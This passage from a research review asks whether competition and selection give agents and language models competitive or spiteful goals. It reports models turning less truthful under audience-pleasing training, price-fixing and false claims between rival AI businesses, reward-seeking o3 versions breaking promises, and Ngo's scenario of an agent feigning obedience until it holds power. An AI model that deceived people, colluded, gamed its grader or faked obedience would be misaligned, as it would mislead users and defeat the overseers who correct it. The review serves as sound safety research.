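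These models take the matching as given, but agents may choose their partners. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) argues that the indirect evolutionary approach is incomplete without partner choice, because preferences influence who meets whom, and matching shapes which preferences evolve. A profit-seeking firm earns 9 against a firm with a weight of 1 and 16 against another profit-seeker. If it could tell the two apart and choose its partner, it would avoid the competitive firm.

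### When a population splits

Selection can sustain more than one type of preference. Alger and Weibull describe a 1995 result by Weibull and Abhijit Banerjee in which aggressive and flexible agents coexist. In the earlier Hawk-Dove game, suppose some agents are committed Hawks, who always play Hawk, while the rest are flexible agents, who care only about their own payoff and can recognise the committed Hawks. The flexible agents play Dove against committed Hawks and play Hawk 40% of the time among themselves. The two types do equally well when about 48% of the population are committed Hawks. Everyone then earns about 0.6 on average, half of what they would earn if all agents were flexible.

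Cheikbossian and Peña (2026), in *Evolutionary branching of social preferences in a public good provision game*, show how a population that starts with one preference can split into several. In their model, groups of agents put effort into a shared good. The weight each agent gives to the others' payoffs is visible and can change slightly through mutation. The outcome depends on how easily one agent's effort can replace another's.

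In simulations of 5,000 agents meeting in pairs, the population settled at a weight of about +0.17 when the agents' efforts depended strongly on each other. When efforts were easier to replace, it settled at −0.25. When they were even easier to replace, it moved towards −0.67 and then split into groups with different weights. At that point, agents who cared more or less about their partners than the residents could spread, because partners readily made up for any shortfall.

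Larger groups made splitting less likely. In one comparison, pairs split, but groups of four settled at a weight of about −0.20. The two-firm game shouldn't split either, because it has *κ* = −1 and splitting in its family of games requires *κ* below −2.

### Why a preference and not a habit?

A firm that always makes 6 units has the same effect on its rival as a firm with a weight of 1, even if it doesn't care about the rival, provided the rival knows about the habit. A fixed habit can also protect a firm from aggressive rivals, because the firm never cuts its output in response to them.

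In *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton therefore let preferences compete with fixed actions. Neither kind of strategy is uniquely stable if working out the best response doesn't reduce fitness. But if it reduces fitness even slightly, the only stable strategy in a single game is to always play the ordinary Nash equilibrium, which for the two firms means making 4 units.

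This happens because, among firms with a weight of 1/3, a firm that always makes 4.5 does as well as the others and saves the cost of thinking. As such firms spread, fewer rivals respond to a competitive preference. Once every firm's output is fixed, selection acts on output directly and brings it to 4.

The result can change when agents play many games. A habit has to specify an action for each game, while a single preference can guide behaviour in all of them. DiGiovanni and colleagues simulated populations of ten agents playing two games from the family that Bester and Güth studied. When the penalty for each additional action to remember was large enough, the populations almost always ended up with preferences instead of habits, unless the games were very similar or one was very rare.

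In one experiment, agents played a mix of two games, a harsh one with *κ* = −0.75 and another with *κ* = 0.05. They became spiteful even when the harsh game made up only a small share of play, and raising its share above about 10% made little further difference. By contrast, an equal mix of games with *κ* = −0.5 and *κ* = +0.5 produced some altruism.

These results depend on the penalties DiGiovanni and colleagues chose. They set the penalty for each additional action at roughly the lowest level that reliably produced preferences, which was 100 to 200 times the penalty for working out a best response. They admit this may look unrealistically large, though it was only around 1% of a typical payoff. They suggest that AI systems trained together might also develop preferences about each other, since neural networks seem biased towards simple solutions, but they didn't test this.

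### Four routes to a spiteful AI

In 2023 the same researchers, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton of the Center on Long-Term Risk, asked in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* how an AI system could come to value harm to others for its own sake. They define spite as any intrinsic motive to frustrate others' preferences, even if it applies only in some conditions. This includes a wish for revenge and hostility towards a particular group. They worry mainly that a spiteful system would be more willing to enter conflicts that harm both sides. The paper describes four ways such a motive could arise in training.

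Spite could serve as a commitment, as it does for the competitive firm. If others believe that a system will accept heavy losses to hurt them, they may give in to its demands. This works only if others can see or infer the system's preferences.

Spite could also directly help an agent score well. If training keeps the agent with the highest score in a group and agents can harm each other, an agent that wants its rivals to fail will often do what training rewards, even if its rivals don't know what it wants.

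A system might learn spite from people. If it trains on examples of people retaliating even when they gain nothing, it may learn to value retaliation itself.

Finally, a motive that was useful in training might extend too far. Agents might learn to cooperate because any defection would bring endless punishment. If no one defects, no one carries out the punishment, so training never corrects its severity. Macé and colleagues see a possible parallel in people, who take revenge in economic games even on partners they know they won't meet again.

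The researchers suggest that developers could reward agents for helping others, search for situations that provoke conflict and penalise spiteful responses, and filter examples of spite out of the training data. Developers could also replace zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same skills, and remove games whose actions are strategic substitutes.

Another proposal is to select agents by absolute instead of relative performance. This would remove the direct reward for harming rivals, but it may not be enough. In the two-firm game, selection on absolute profit still favours a weight of 1/3 if the firms can see each other's preferences. Developers would also need to change the game or hide the agents' preferences from each other.

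Macé and colleagues think reducing spite is only moderately more likely to do good than harm. An AI that shares human values might get worse deals if others saw it as less willing to fight. Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small, partly because others may not know enough about the AI's preferences to respond to them. But that uncertainty would also make spite less useful as a commitment, which would weaken the first route.

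It is also hard to tell spite from justified punishment. Developers may want an AI to punish others for breaking agreements, and a spiteful system could behave the same way. Macé and colleagues call for better tests and for evidence that reducing spite doesn't make systems much less capable.

Their greatest doubt is whether developers could influence a system's final goals in the cases that matter most, where training has failed to give it the goals they intended. If motives formed early in training tend to last, developers would have to predict both which motives would form and how those would turn into lasting goals. If early motives matter little, the choice of training objective could still reduce spite, but only if the system adopted a goal close to that objective. A system that pretended to share the objective might keep a spiteful goal whatever the developers rewarded.

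## What internal rewards have been bred in populations of learning agents?

Populations of learning agents have evolved rewards for tagging opponents, for other agents' success and for staying away from other agents. The rewards that evolved depended on both the selection rule and which rewards the experimenters allowed. None of the main experiments up to 2026 clearly produced a reward for beating others for its own sake, though few of them allowed one to evolve.

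### How selection can shape a reward

Each agent in these experiments inherits a reward function, a rule that turns what happens to the agent into a number. In the inner loop, the agent learns to raise this number. The outer loop selects agents by a separate measure of fitness, such as matches won, and copies the fittest with small changes to their reward functions. The copies then go through the inner loop themselves.

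David Ackley and Michael Littman built an early system of this kind in 1991. Each creature in their simulated world inherited an action network, which chose what it did, and an evaluation network, which rated how good its situation was. The evaluation network stayed fixed for life, while learning changed the action network to make actions that led to better ratings more likely. Evolution, rather than a programmer, shaped the ratings, because creatures with useful ones tended to live long enough to reproduce. Populations that both learned and evolved did better than those that only learned or only evolved.

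### Capture the Flag

*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues at DeepMind, 2018) applied the idea to a video game in which two teams of two try to carry each other's flag back to their own base. Tagging an opponent sends it back to its base and makes it drop any flag it is carrying. The team with more captures after five minutes wins.

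Each player takes 4,500 actions in a game, so a single reward for winning gives little information about which actions helped. Agents that received only this reward learned nothing. Jaderberg and colleagues therefore gave each of 30 agents its own weights on 13 events. The table shows some of them, with the points the standard game awards.

| Event | Sign of the agent's weight | Standard points |
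| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent captures the flag | + | 6 |
| Teammate captures the flag | + | 5 |
| Agent tags an opponent carrying the flag | + | 2 |
| Agent tags an opponent without the flag | + | 1 |
| Agent picks up the flag | + | 1 |
| Opponents capture the flag | − | 0 |
| Agent gets tagged | − | 0 |

The weights started at random sizes between 0.1 and 10. The system periodically picked two agents and estimated how often a team of copies of one would beat a team of copies of the other. If one agent was too weak, the system replaced it with a copy of the stronger one. Each copied weight had a 5% chance of rising or falling by 20%. Unlike the offspring in Ackley and Littman's world, the copies inherited everything the stronger agent had learned.

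Early in training, the agents' internal rewards gave a large weight to picking up the opponents' flag. That weight later shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for a capture by the opponents both doubled. Towards the end, the agents also spent more time defending their own base. Selection may have favoured these changes because they helped agents win. But since agents passed on their reward weights and skills together, a weight could also have spread just because a skilled agent had it. Jaderberg and colleagues show this history for only three of the 13 events.

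Evolved rewards seem to have helped. In a test with flags but no opponents, pairs of agents with evolved rewards scored 23 flags per match, while pairs trained on the standard points in the same kind of population scored 14. However, the standard points include no penalties, and no comparison group used all 13 weights without evolving them. Some of the gain may therefore have come from rewarding more events.

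Several of these rewards concern rivals, but evolution didn't create those rewards. Jaderberg and colleagues set the signs at the start, and evolution could change only how much each event mattered, because raising or lowering a weight by 20% can't change its sign. The game is also zero-sum, so preventing a capture helps a team win just as making one does. The rewards couldn't single out particular rivals, because the same two agents could be opponents in one game and teammates in the next.

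### Motives in social dilemmas

Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, let an agent's reward depend on how well others were doing. Their agents played two games in groups of five, earning a point for each apple they collected. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some players leave the orchard to clean a polluted water supply, which earns no points. In Harvest, apples grow back only near other apples, so picking too many destroys the crop. In either game, a player can also give up 1 point to tag another, who then loses 50.

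Each agent's reward was its own points plus the output of a small *reward network*, which took the recent earnings of all five players as input. The network's weights could change sign, so in principle an agent could evolve to value others' success or their failure.

Wang and colleagues compared random matching with assortative matching, which grouped agents by how cooperative they had recently been. They also tried giving all five players in a game the same reward network. They still selected each player's behaviour only by its own points, but selected the shared network by the group's total.

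| Reward network | Matching | Group's total score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Random | 0 in Cleanup, 400 in Harvest |
| None | Assortative | The same |
| One for each agent | Random | No better in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
| One for each agent | Assortative | Very high in both |
| One shared by all five players | Random | As high as with assortative matching |

Assortative matching thus worked only when agents could also evolve a concern for others. Sharing a reward network worked without any sorting of agents. A shared network couldn't gain by making one player exploit the rest, because their losses also counted against it.

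Whether selection favors tagging depends on the selection rule. A tag lowers the group's total by 51 points, which counts heavily against a shared network. If selection instead compared each of the 50 agents in the population with the average of the other 49, the tagger would lose 1 point but that average would fall by 50/49, or about 1.02, so selection would slightly favor tagging. In Harvest, players with individual networks did tag each other more than players with the best shared networks.

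In Cleanup, the best shared networks made other players' earnings rewarding. In Harvest, they had two large weights with opposite signs, and Wang and colleagues suggest that a more complex motive was needed to stop others from taking too many apples. The team reports the final weights only for shared networks. The individual networks' weights would be more useful for our question, because they could show whether selfish selection had made agents indifferent to others or pleased by their losses.

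The experiment also assumed that every agent knew exactly what the others were earning. A concern for others might be harder to evolve if agents had to guess, or if others could deceive them.

### Inherited rewards in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Dridi and Akçay (2016), in *Learning to cooperate*, modelled agents that play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with one partner for life. Each agent inherits four reward values, one for each outcome of a round. Selection acts on material payoffs, as in the indirect evolutionary approach. Suppose that cooperating costs an agent 1 and gives its partner 3. The four types that Dridi and Akçay analysed first are:

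| | Both cooperate | Agent cooperates, partner defects | Agent defects, partner cooperates | Both defect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Material payoff | 2 | −1 | 3 | 0 |
| Realistic | + | − | + | 0 |
| Other-regarding | + | + | − | − |
| Selfish | − | − | + | + |
| Manipulator | + | − | + | − |

After each round, an agent adds its reward to a running value for the action it took, and it usually chooses the action with the higher value. A positive reward therefore strengthens an action even if the other action would have brought a larger reward. This is how two Realistic agents can learn to cooperate, although each would gain by exploiting the other. A learner that compared the average reward from each action would be more likely to defect.

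Selfish agents always learn to defect and earn 0 from each other. A few Realistic agents can spread among them, because Realistic agents also learn to defect against Selfish agents but sometimes cooperate with each other. Other-regarding agents earn 2 from each other, but a Realistic agent that meets one earns either 2 or 3, so Realistic agents can spread among them too. Other-regarding agents can survive only in a mixture that includes Realistic ones. A population of Realistic agents or of Manipulators can be stable, depending on the payoffs and how often pairs learn to cooperate.

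Dridi and Akçay then let all four values evolve freely in simulations. Of the 16 possible patterns of positive and negative rewards, six each appeared more than 10% of the time. These included all four patterns that reward mutual cooperation and punish being exploited. The other two were Selfish and a pattern that rewards everything except mutual cooperation. The pattern that rewards only exploiting the partner, which would be closest to a wish to win, was not among the six.

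In 2009, Akçay and other colleagues studied animals that act on inherited objectives. Dridi and Akçay cite that work for the idea that an animal may maximise its own fitness by caring about others. This can happen when partners respond to each other, as in Bester and Güth's game.

### Predators, prey and food

In *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2025), simulated prey ate food and predators ate prey. Each animal's chances of reproducing and dying depended on its energy, with no ranking of the agents. The animals inherited reward weights for eating, moving, and being close to prey or predators, which all started near zero and could evolve in either direction. Newborns inherited no skills and had to learn everything from these rewards.

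In most runs under standard conditions, prey evolved a positive reward for being near other prey. This reward was larger when predators had wider mouths and could catch prey more easily, which suggests that grouping helped protect prey. When food was scarcer, more of the prey evolved a negative reward for company. In a world with dangerous pits instead of predators, the reward for company was negative in all five runs that Kanagawa and Doya analysed.

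The two kinds of prey could also coexist. In one run, the population split into a sociable group that mostly found predators rewarding and a more solitary group that turned away from them more sharply. The solitary group eventually became more numerous.

A prey animal that avoids company has more food to itself, whether or not the others starve, so competition for food can favour a dislike of company. But a wish to see others fail couldn't evolve, because none of the weights referred to another animal's success or failure.

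Predators with the widest mouths usually evolved a negative reward for eating. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that this restraint kept them from wiping out their prey. In a run they analysed separately, predators with a strong reward for eating died out after the prey population collapsed. However, it isn't clear why selection among individuals would favour restraint, since it helps all the predators while a greedier individual gets more food for itself. There were only about 22 predators at a time, so chance may have played a large part.

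### Rewards written by language models

Language models can now write reward functions as code, so the outer loop no longer has to choose from a short list of weights. In *EvoNav* (2026), a language model writes reward functions for robot navigation, alters them to fix weaknesses and combines the strengths of different ones. *An Automated Reinforcement Learning Reward Design Framework with Large Language Model* (2025) does something similar for vehicles that drive in a group. Its language model can add or remove parts of a reward, change their weights or start again with a new idea.

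Such a system could easily write a reward for an agent's own score minus its rival's. But *EvoNav* selects rewards by fixed performance measures, and the vehicles have to cooperate, so neither project shows which rewards competition between agents would favour. In the experiment by Kumar, Singh and colleagues, a language model rewrote the constitutions of competing teams, but these were instructions, not rewards.

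Researchers can also base a reward on evolutionary theory without evolving the reward itself. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) proposes adding other agents' payoffs to an agent's reward, each weighted by how closely that other agent is related to it. If a partner with a relatedness of one half earns 4 points, the agent's reward rises by 2. Any concern for relatives that resulted would come from the designers' choice of reward.

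### Does a reward show what an agent wants?

Google DeepMind (2019) wrote that learned rewards let the Capture the Flag agents "generate their own internal goals". But the trained agent may instead pursue something correlated with the reward, or may have only habits, not goals.

In the world with pits, for example, agents evolved a positive reward for approaching the pits, although falling into one drained 10 units of energy. Kanagawa and Doya think this happened because food often collected around the pits. Someone who saw only the weights might mistake this for a reward for getting hurt. A reward for a rival's failure could likewise evolve because that failure usually came with food or points, without the agent valuing it for its own sake.

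Even a complete description of the agents' rewards may not be enough to predict their behaviour. In Dridi and Akçay's model, one pair of Realistic agents can learn to cooperate while another pair with identical rewards learns to defect. Chance events in the early rounds can determine which happens.

To find out what an agent pursues, we have to see what it does in new situations. In a test without opponents, the full version of the Capture the Flag agent, which also had a better memory system, scored 37 flags per match, compared with 44 for a version trained specially for that task. The agents kept collecting flags when there was no one to beat, which is some evidence of a goal that doesn't depend on rivals. The test can't show whether beating opponents was also a goal. To find out, an experimenter could add players from another team who can't affect the score and see whether the agents give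 up flags to tag them.

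## What do language models learn from competing with one another?

Language models trained by competition have become better at reasoning, resisting attacks and pleasing the audiences that judge them. Some have also become less truthful. These results don't show that the models came to value winning for its own sake, because simpler explanations fit the evidence at least as well.

Some experiments use competition to train a model's *weights*, the numbers inside the network that determine how it responds. Others put an already trained model in a competitive situation without changing its weights, for instance by telling it that only one participant can win. The second kind can show how a model behaves among rivals, but only training can instil a new goal in the model itself, so any goal behind that behaviour must come from earlier training or from the instructions. The experiment with evolving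 constitutions lies in between, because selection rewrote the agents' instructions but left their weights unchanged.

### Self-play on simple games

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on noughts and crosses, a simplified form of poker and a negotiation game. One model played both sides and received a reward only at the end of each game: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Negotiation can normally leave both sides better off, but under this scoring one side could win only if the other lost.

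One side of a game may have a better chance of winning, so the training subtracted each side's average result in that game from its individual results. Suppose the player who moves first in noughts and crosses averages 0.4 and the second averages −0.4. A win, scored as 1, then counts as 0.6 for the first player and 1.4 for the second. Without this correction, the models stopped reasoning before they moved and did worse on reasoning tests.

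The table gives the average percentage of correct answers on eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. The middle column is for models that copied 25,000 games played by a stronger model instead of playing their own.

| Model | Before training | After copying games | After self-play |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
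| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The last two models had already had more training of other kinds, and they gained only 1 or 2 points. For the two Qwen models, copying games produced more than half of the gain, so much of the benefit came from the games rather than from competing. The opponent also mattered. A model trained only against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite went from winning none of its games to winning 62.5%, yet it improved less on the reasoning tests than the self-play model did.

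Liu and colleagues also looked at which habits carried over from the games to mathematics. Late in training, the model reasoned case by case in 72% of games and 71% of mathematics solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions, presumably because fewer mathematics problems require it.

A mathematics problem has no opponent, so these results can't show whether a wish to win carried over as well.

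### Attackers and defenders

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) trained an attacker and a defender with separate weights, as PopuLoRA did with its teachers and students. The attacker reworded harmful and harmless requests. The defender tried to steer away from the harmful ones and help with the rest, and the attacker gained when the defender mistook one kind for the other. Paulus and colleagues avoided a zero-sum game because the attacker could have won it by making the defender write nonsense.

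On one standard test, the success rate of attacks against a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 31.6% to 4.7%. A Llama-based defender also became safer, but its rate of compliance with harmless requests fell from 98.8% to 69.9% on one of two tests.

Competition explains only part of the improvement. When the attacker didn't learn to attack better, the Qwen defender's rate was 5.1% instead of 4.7% on one test and 16.6% instead of 8.5% on another. The form of judging mattered more. A judge model normally compared two outputs from the same model and picked the better one. When it scored each output separately, the rate on the first test was 14.1%. Paulus and colleagues suggest that separate scores were easier for the models to exploit.

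The attacker and defender worked against each other, but neither had to outperform the other. An attack received its reward for doing better than another attack from the same model.

### Writing to please an audience

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that competitive training can make models behave worse. El and Zou trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini with different life stories, each chose the message they preferred. The model then trained on the message the majority chose and on the reasoning that had led to it. In a variant called text feedback, it also learned to predict the audience's comments.

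With text feedback, the trained models beat their original versions in 50.5% to 57.5% of comparisons, depending on the model and task. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 cases.

El and Zou used GPT-4o to look for misconduct in messages about 1,024 new items per task. The models had instructions to stay truthful. The table gives the percentage of messages with each kind of misconduct, before and after training with text feedback.

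| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |
| Social media: encouraging harmful behaviour | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |

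Nine of the ten rates rose. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts increased by 188.6%, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49. The exception was disinformation in Llama's posts, which fell from about 80 to 57, still more than Qwen's. Most of the other changes were small. For example, Qwen's misrepresentation in sales rose by 39.6%, but that is only about four more messages in 1,024.

The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the figures come from different training runs, which makes the trade-off look neater than it was. Llama made the 6.3-point gain under the simpler method, which raised its misrepresentation by 5.7%, while the 14.0% rise came with text feedback.

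El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and similar facts instead of life stories. The trained models' average advantage was larger in sales and elections and about the same on social media. Misconduct increased less consistently, rising in eight of ten cases with text feedback and in five of ten with the simpler method. Misrepresentation and populist rhetoric rose in every case, but the other problems often became less common.

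Misconduct rose more consistently with one audience than with the other, which suggests that the models learned what each audience liked rather than simply becoming more willing to do anything to win. Invented details can make a pitch more persuasive, and the simulated people couldn't penalise them because they saw only the two messages, not the original product description or news story. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't give the material.

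The models also couldn't harm a rival. Both messages came from the same model, and neither could affect how the audience read the other, except by being better or worse. An audience that rated each message separately might have taught the models the same habits. Both of El and Zou's training methods used paired choices, so we can't tell from their results how much the competition itself added.

### Debates with one survivor

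Competitive behaviour can appear without any training. In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) had four leading models of the time (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4) discuss a task over several rounds. In the competitive version, the researchers told the models that the discussion was a zero-sum game with one winner and that the loser would be "removed from the platform". Another model scored the participants' answers for flattery, inflammatory language, belittling opponents and exaggerating their own merits.

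| Task | Ordinary debate | Competitive debate | Competitive debate with a fair judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factual questions | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Open research questions | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| Persuasive essays | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.71 |

These are average scores for competitive behaviour, which rose most on tasks without a single right answer. The work also got worse, with accuracy on the factual questions falling from 24% to 20% and the factuality score for the essays from 0.50 to 0.26. A fair judge, which commented on the quality of each proposal after every round, reduced the competitive behaviour. It also improved factuality on the two open-ended tasks, but accuracy on the factual questions dropped to 10%.

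The instructions introduced a single winner, an evaluator to convince and a threat of removal all at once, so we can't tell which of them caused the change. The models had also been told to treat the debate as a contest, so their boasting may show only that they know how people behave in contests.

After each debate, the researchers asked every model about the other participants twice, once after telling it that it had won and once after telling it that it had lost. Most models praised the others at least 90% of the time in both cases. The exception was Gemini, which criticised the others 59.6% of the time when told it had won. Answers to a questionnaire are weak evidence of what a model wants, but these are consistent with the models' behaviour depending mainly on the situation.

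### Rival vending businesses

*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) studied 13 frontier models. The models, usually four at a time, ran vending machines at the same location for a simulated year. Each started with $500, set its own prices, bought its own stock and could email the others. The models were told to run their businesses profitably, but weren't told to deceive anyone or to avoid doing so.

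Twelve of the models had also run the same kind of business alone. They earned an average of $3,076 alone and $1,447 among competitors, and nine of the twelve earned less with competitors. Businesses that share customers and compete on price would normally earn less, so this doesn't show that the models harmed each other on purpose.

Across 20 simulations, a classifier judged 12.6% of the 2,583 emails to be misaligned, meaning they contained a false claim, manipulation, a threat or a proposal to fix prices. Classifiers based on two other models gave 11.5% and 10.4%. A model trading alone has no competitors to email, so there is no baseline for judging whether competition made the models less honest.

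About 65% of the misaligned emails contained false factual claims, most of them about past payments or deliveries. The models could have checked every false claim about a payment against their own bank records. Li and colleagues had summaries of the reasoning behind some of the false claims, and their main classifier found no explicit intention to deceive in any of these summaries. The summaries are incomplete, so some of the claims may have been lies, but carelessness could explain many of them.

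About 21% of the misaligned emails involved collusion. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 suggested to Gemini 3 Pro that they charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water, to protect everyone's profit margins. A wish to beat rivals doesn't explain this misconduct well. As in the two-firm game, such an agreement can raise both firms' profits without giving either a lead, so a firm that cared only about its lead would have no reason to agree unless it planned to cheat.

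A model's behaviour also varied with how others had treated it. The odds that an email was misaligned were 1.65 times as high if the sender had recently received a misaligned email from the same competitor. How well a model ran a business alone didn't predict how often it sent misaligned emails. Li and colleagues observed these patterns without testing them experimentally, so they can't show that one misaligned email caused another.

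### Pursuing the grader instead of victory

A model may do well in competitive training because it has learned to satisfy its *grader*, the process that scores its output. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls a model a *reward-seeker* to the extent that it works out what its grader rewards and acts on that. Such a model might lie in a sales pitch or belittle an opponent if it expected the grader to reward this, without caring whether anyone else lost.

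Højmark and colleagues tested this with saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, while the other set reversed the two preferences. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

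| | Documents say grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say grader rewards honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early version of o3 | 40% | 24% |
| Late version of o3 | 87% | 9% |

The late version responded much more strongly to what it believed about the grader, which is good evidence that reward-seeking grew during the run. This may not happen in every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with saved versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

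A model can also get high rewards in unintended ways without thinking about a grader. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) gives the example of a game-playing agent that scored points by driving a boat in circles, though it had no concept of a reward. Similarly, the models in *Moloch's Bargain* may have learned only that specific details sell, without aiming to please an audience or beat a competitor.

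Training could favour any of these habits if they went along with success. The *Price equation* from evolutionary biology describes how this works:

change in a trait's average = (covariance of trait and fitness) ÷ (average fitness) + (effect of changes during copying)

Suppose a model thinks about how to beat its opponent in 10% of its games and wins 60% of those, compared with 50% of the rest. The covariance between this thinking and winning is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009, and the average fitness, or win rate, is 0.51. If training reinforces games in proportion to wins and nothing else changes, the share of games with this thinking rises by 0.009/0.51, from 10% to about 11.8%. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that the equation accurately tracked features inside a language model as it learned to solve school mathematics problems. The experiment didn't identify what those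 features meant, so it doesn't show how a goal would spread.

Thinking about the grader could help with any graded task, while thinking about an opponent helps only in contests. Suppose each raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points where it applies, and a tenth of the training tasks are contests. Averaged over all tasks, thinking about the grader adds 10 points and thinking about opponents adds 1. *Physics of RL* makes a related argument using a simple mathematical model in which more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring such training pressures, so researchers can test these kinds of arguments quantitatively.

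This argument is weaker for a model trained only on contests, as in *SPIRAL*, because a model that wants to win would make the same moves there as one that wants reward. A model can also seek reward to serve another goal. If it wanted to outdo its rivals, it would have good reason to please a grader that ranked them, and the method of Højmark and colleagues doesn't distinguish between wanting approval for its own sake and wanting it as a means to something else.

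### A higher score or a larger lead

To separate these goals, experimenters could adapt the test suggested earlier for an agent that plays Tit for Tat. In a setting unlike its training, a language model would choose between a higher score and a larger lead, such as 10 points for itself and 10 for another player, or 8 for itself and 4 for the other. The experimenters could first use invented documents, as Højmark and colleagues did, to teach one copy of the model that graders reward points and another copy that graders reward the lead.

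| What the model pursues | Choice if it believes graders reward points | Choice if it believes graders reward the lead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its own score | 10 and 10 | 10 and 10 |
| A larger lead | 8 and 4 | 8 and 4 |
| The grader's approval | 10 and 10 | 8 and 4 |

Changing the numbers would show how strong a competitive preference is. If a model values its own points minus *k* times the other player's, it prefers the second option when

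8 − 4*k* > 10 − 10*k*

which means that *k* is greater than 1/3. If the second option gave the model 9 points instead of 8, it would prefer that option whenever *k* was above 1/6. The experimenters should also include choices in which the model is already ahead or behind. A model might give up points to catch up with another player because it dislikes falling behind, and yet have no wish to extend a lead.

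The choice alone couldn't show that competition caused the preference, because the model might have learned it from human writing. To test this, experimenters would need to train two copies of one model on the same game against the same opponents, rewarding one copy for its own points and the other for its points minus its opponent's. A negotiation game in which both sides can gain would suit this well, because the two rewards would favour different behaviour.

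The models might recognise the choice as a test and pick whatever looked better. Højmark and colleagues saw this happen when they described a grader's preferences in the instructions, which is one reason they used documents instead. Hiding the choice inside a longer task and varying the other player would also help. If the copy trained for a lead gave up more points than the other copy did to hold back strangers, regardless of what it believed about the grader, that would be strong evidence that competition had produced a competitive goal.

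## Do human evolution and market selection predict competitive goals in AI?

Human evolution and market selection both suggest that AI could acquire competitive goals, but neither lets us predict that it will. People care about rank, but they evolved among others who could reject or punish anyone who pursued it too aggressively. In the market, companies and customers choose which AI systems to copy, and they can select for obedience as well as aggression.

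### Ngo's argument from human rivalry

The AI researcher Richard Ngo made the argument from human evolution in two online posts, *Multi-agent safety* (2020) and *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety* (2021). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities about as broad as a person's. He thinks competition between people plausibly drove the evolution of deception, manipulation and the desire for power. If developers train AGI by making many agents compete, the agents may develop similar traits.

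These traits could arise without being directly rewarded. Ngo imagines agents that are rewarded only for gathering food in a simulated world. To gather more, they might invent ways to communicate, form coalitions or work out the physics of their world. OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents similarly learned to build shelters, although they received no reward for moving boxes.

Those are skills, but Ngo expects some useful habits to become motives. Gathering resources and building coalitions help in almost any situation, so an agent trained for long enough may come to want them for their own sake. If developers then retrained the agent to run a company, it could stop wanting to amass resources, or it could realise that it would get more in the long run by seeming obedient until it had more power. Ngo thinks pretence is more likely, because it takes only one extra inference, while losing the motive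 means undoing something that training reinforced for a long time.

Ngo suggests giving the agents human instructions early in training and rewarding them for obeying, especially when the instructions go against their existing motives. Commenters on *Multi-agent safety* objected that an agent might obey only because obedience helps it survive. They also argued that if every agent obeys a voice from the sky, any agent can gain by imitating it, for example by climbing a tree and shouting "bring food". The agents would then learn to distrust instructions that didn't match the exact format their trainers used.

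The argument also depends on a kind of training that is not the main kind developers use. Today's language models learn first from human writing, so they could pick up competitive motives from it without going through anything like human evolution.

### Did rivalry make people intelligent?

In 1976 the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey proposed that primates need their intelligence mainly to deal with one another. The biologist Richard Alexander later argued that once our ancestors had largely overcome predators and other natural dangers, their greatest challenge was other people. Each gain in cunning would have made people harder for their rivals to outwit, creating an arms race within the species.

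Early comparisons supported this idea, since primates in larger groups tend to have a larger neocortex, the brain's outer layer. But in 2017 Alex DeCasien and colleagues compared more than 140 primate species and found that diet predicted brain size better than group size did.

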